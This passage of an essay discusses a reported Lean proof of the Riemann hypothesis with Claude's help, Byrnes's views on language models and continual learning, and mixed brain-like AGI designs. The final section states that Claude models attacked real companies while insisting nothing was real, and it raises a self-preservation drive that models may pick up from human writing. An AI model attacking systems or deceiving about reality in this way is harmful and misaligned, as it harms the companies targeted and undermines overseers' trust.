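Byrnes could point to the human share of the work. Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. But Alpöge also credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Guiding the search does not make that suggestion his, just as pointing a student towards a promising area does not make the student's best idea the supervisor's.

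A better reply is that mathematics suits this sort of system unusually well. Lean can check each step immediately, so developers can reward enormous numbers of correct proofs, and a model can try thousands of approaches without anyone having to judge them. Running a company or a war provides no such immediate check. By June 2026 Byrnes had already stopped using the word "plateau" for his view. He compared language models to chess engines, which improve every year but will never take over the world. He expects the models to stay worse than people at the sort of research that produces a new kind of AI.

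This reply creates a problem for his wider position. If the proofs came from imitation, imitation can achieve much more than he thought. If they came from reinforcement, today's leading systems already owe some of their most impressive abilities to the process he expects to produce ruthless machines, so their origins in human text should reassure him less.

The proof also bears on his point about learning over time. A library of 17 million lines is a kind of memory. Once the checker has accepted a result, a fresh copy of the model can build on it without rediscovering it and without any change to the model's weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and a long context can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. The Riemann proof suggests that this can work well where a checker keeps mistakes out of the notes. A model that kept its own records of a negotiation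 or a biology experiment would have no such protection, and one wrong entry could mislead every later copy.

Some sceptics instead judge AI by whether mathematicians start taking new concepts from it, and not only new theorems. The first version of the proof did badly by that test. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". But less than a week after the announcement, Claude had cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. That is still very long, though a team of specialists could read it. The experts who unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof have already shown that people can learn from such work. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are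 Cheap*, instead sees the human role in deciding which mathematics is worth doing.

Tests like these can become excuses for not changing one's mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes people who respond to each new feat by saying that nobody ever doubted it was possible, then name another that would really change their minds. This criticism applies less to Byrnes than to many, because he had set out his argument about continual learning by March, before the autumn proofs. He has not changed his view since. On 4 December, two weeks after the Riemann announcement, Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, again described the cortex's algorithm as different from language models and more powerful. He notes that he copied that part of the review from the previous year with minor updates, so it restates his view without addressing the new evidence. His narrower claim,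 about inventing new kinds of AI, is still unresolved, but it would clearly fail if a language model designed its own successor.

### If a mixed system arrives first

The first AGI may well be none of the three designs that Bostrom and Eth compared. *My research agenda and work* argues that the most likely route is a language model with added systems for continuous learning and executive function (the ability to hold on to a goal and manage its own work), though it allows that a brain-like design could still overtake this one. Others suspect that language models need some equivalent of the brain structures beneath the cortex more than they need a better cortex. If so, AGI might be a language model with some animal-like parts attached.

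The choice between approaches then becomes a series of smaller choices about which brain-like features to add. Continuous learning would make a model harder to inspect, as it does a brain-like AGI, because the model would keep changing. A drive for self-preservation would add a motive that the model may already have picked up from human writing. A working copy of human sympathy might be worth having even in a machine otherwise nothing like an animal. Knowledge of the brain's drives would therefore still have some value, but designers would have to find out whether a reward modelled on the hypothalamus does anything useful in a network that learned most of what it knows from text.

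The argument about two transitions also applies to mixed systems. Like emulations, they would be fast and numerous, and they could help people prepare for more powerful AI. But they would have to reduce the later risk by at least as much as their own arrival added. Eth trusted emulations with that job largely because they would inherit human values from a particular person whom others had chosen. A language model is not a copy of any such person, and it is doubtful that the Claude models that attacked real companies while insisting that nothing was real could be trusted to manage the next transition.

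They might be more useful as mathematicians. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, which helps with the guarantees Bostrom wanted, but he also wanted the builders to understand what they had made. For a few days after the Riemann hypothesis was proved, everyone could be sure it was true, but hardly anyone could say why. A company might one day receive a proof about its own AI that hardly anyone understands.
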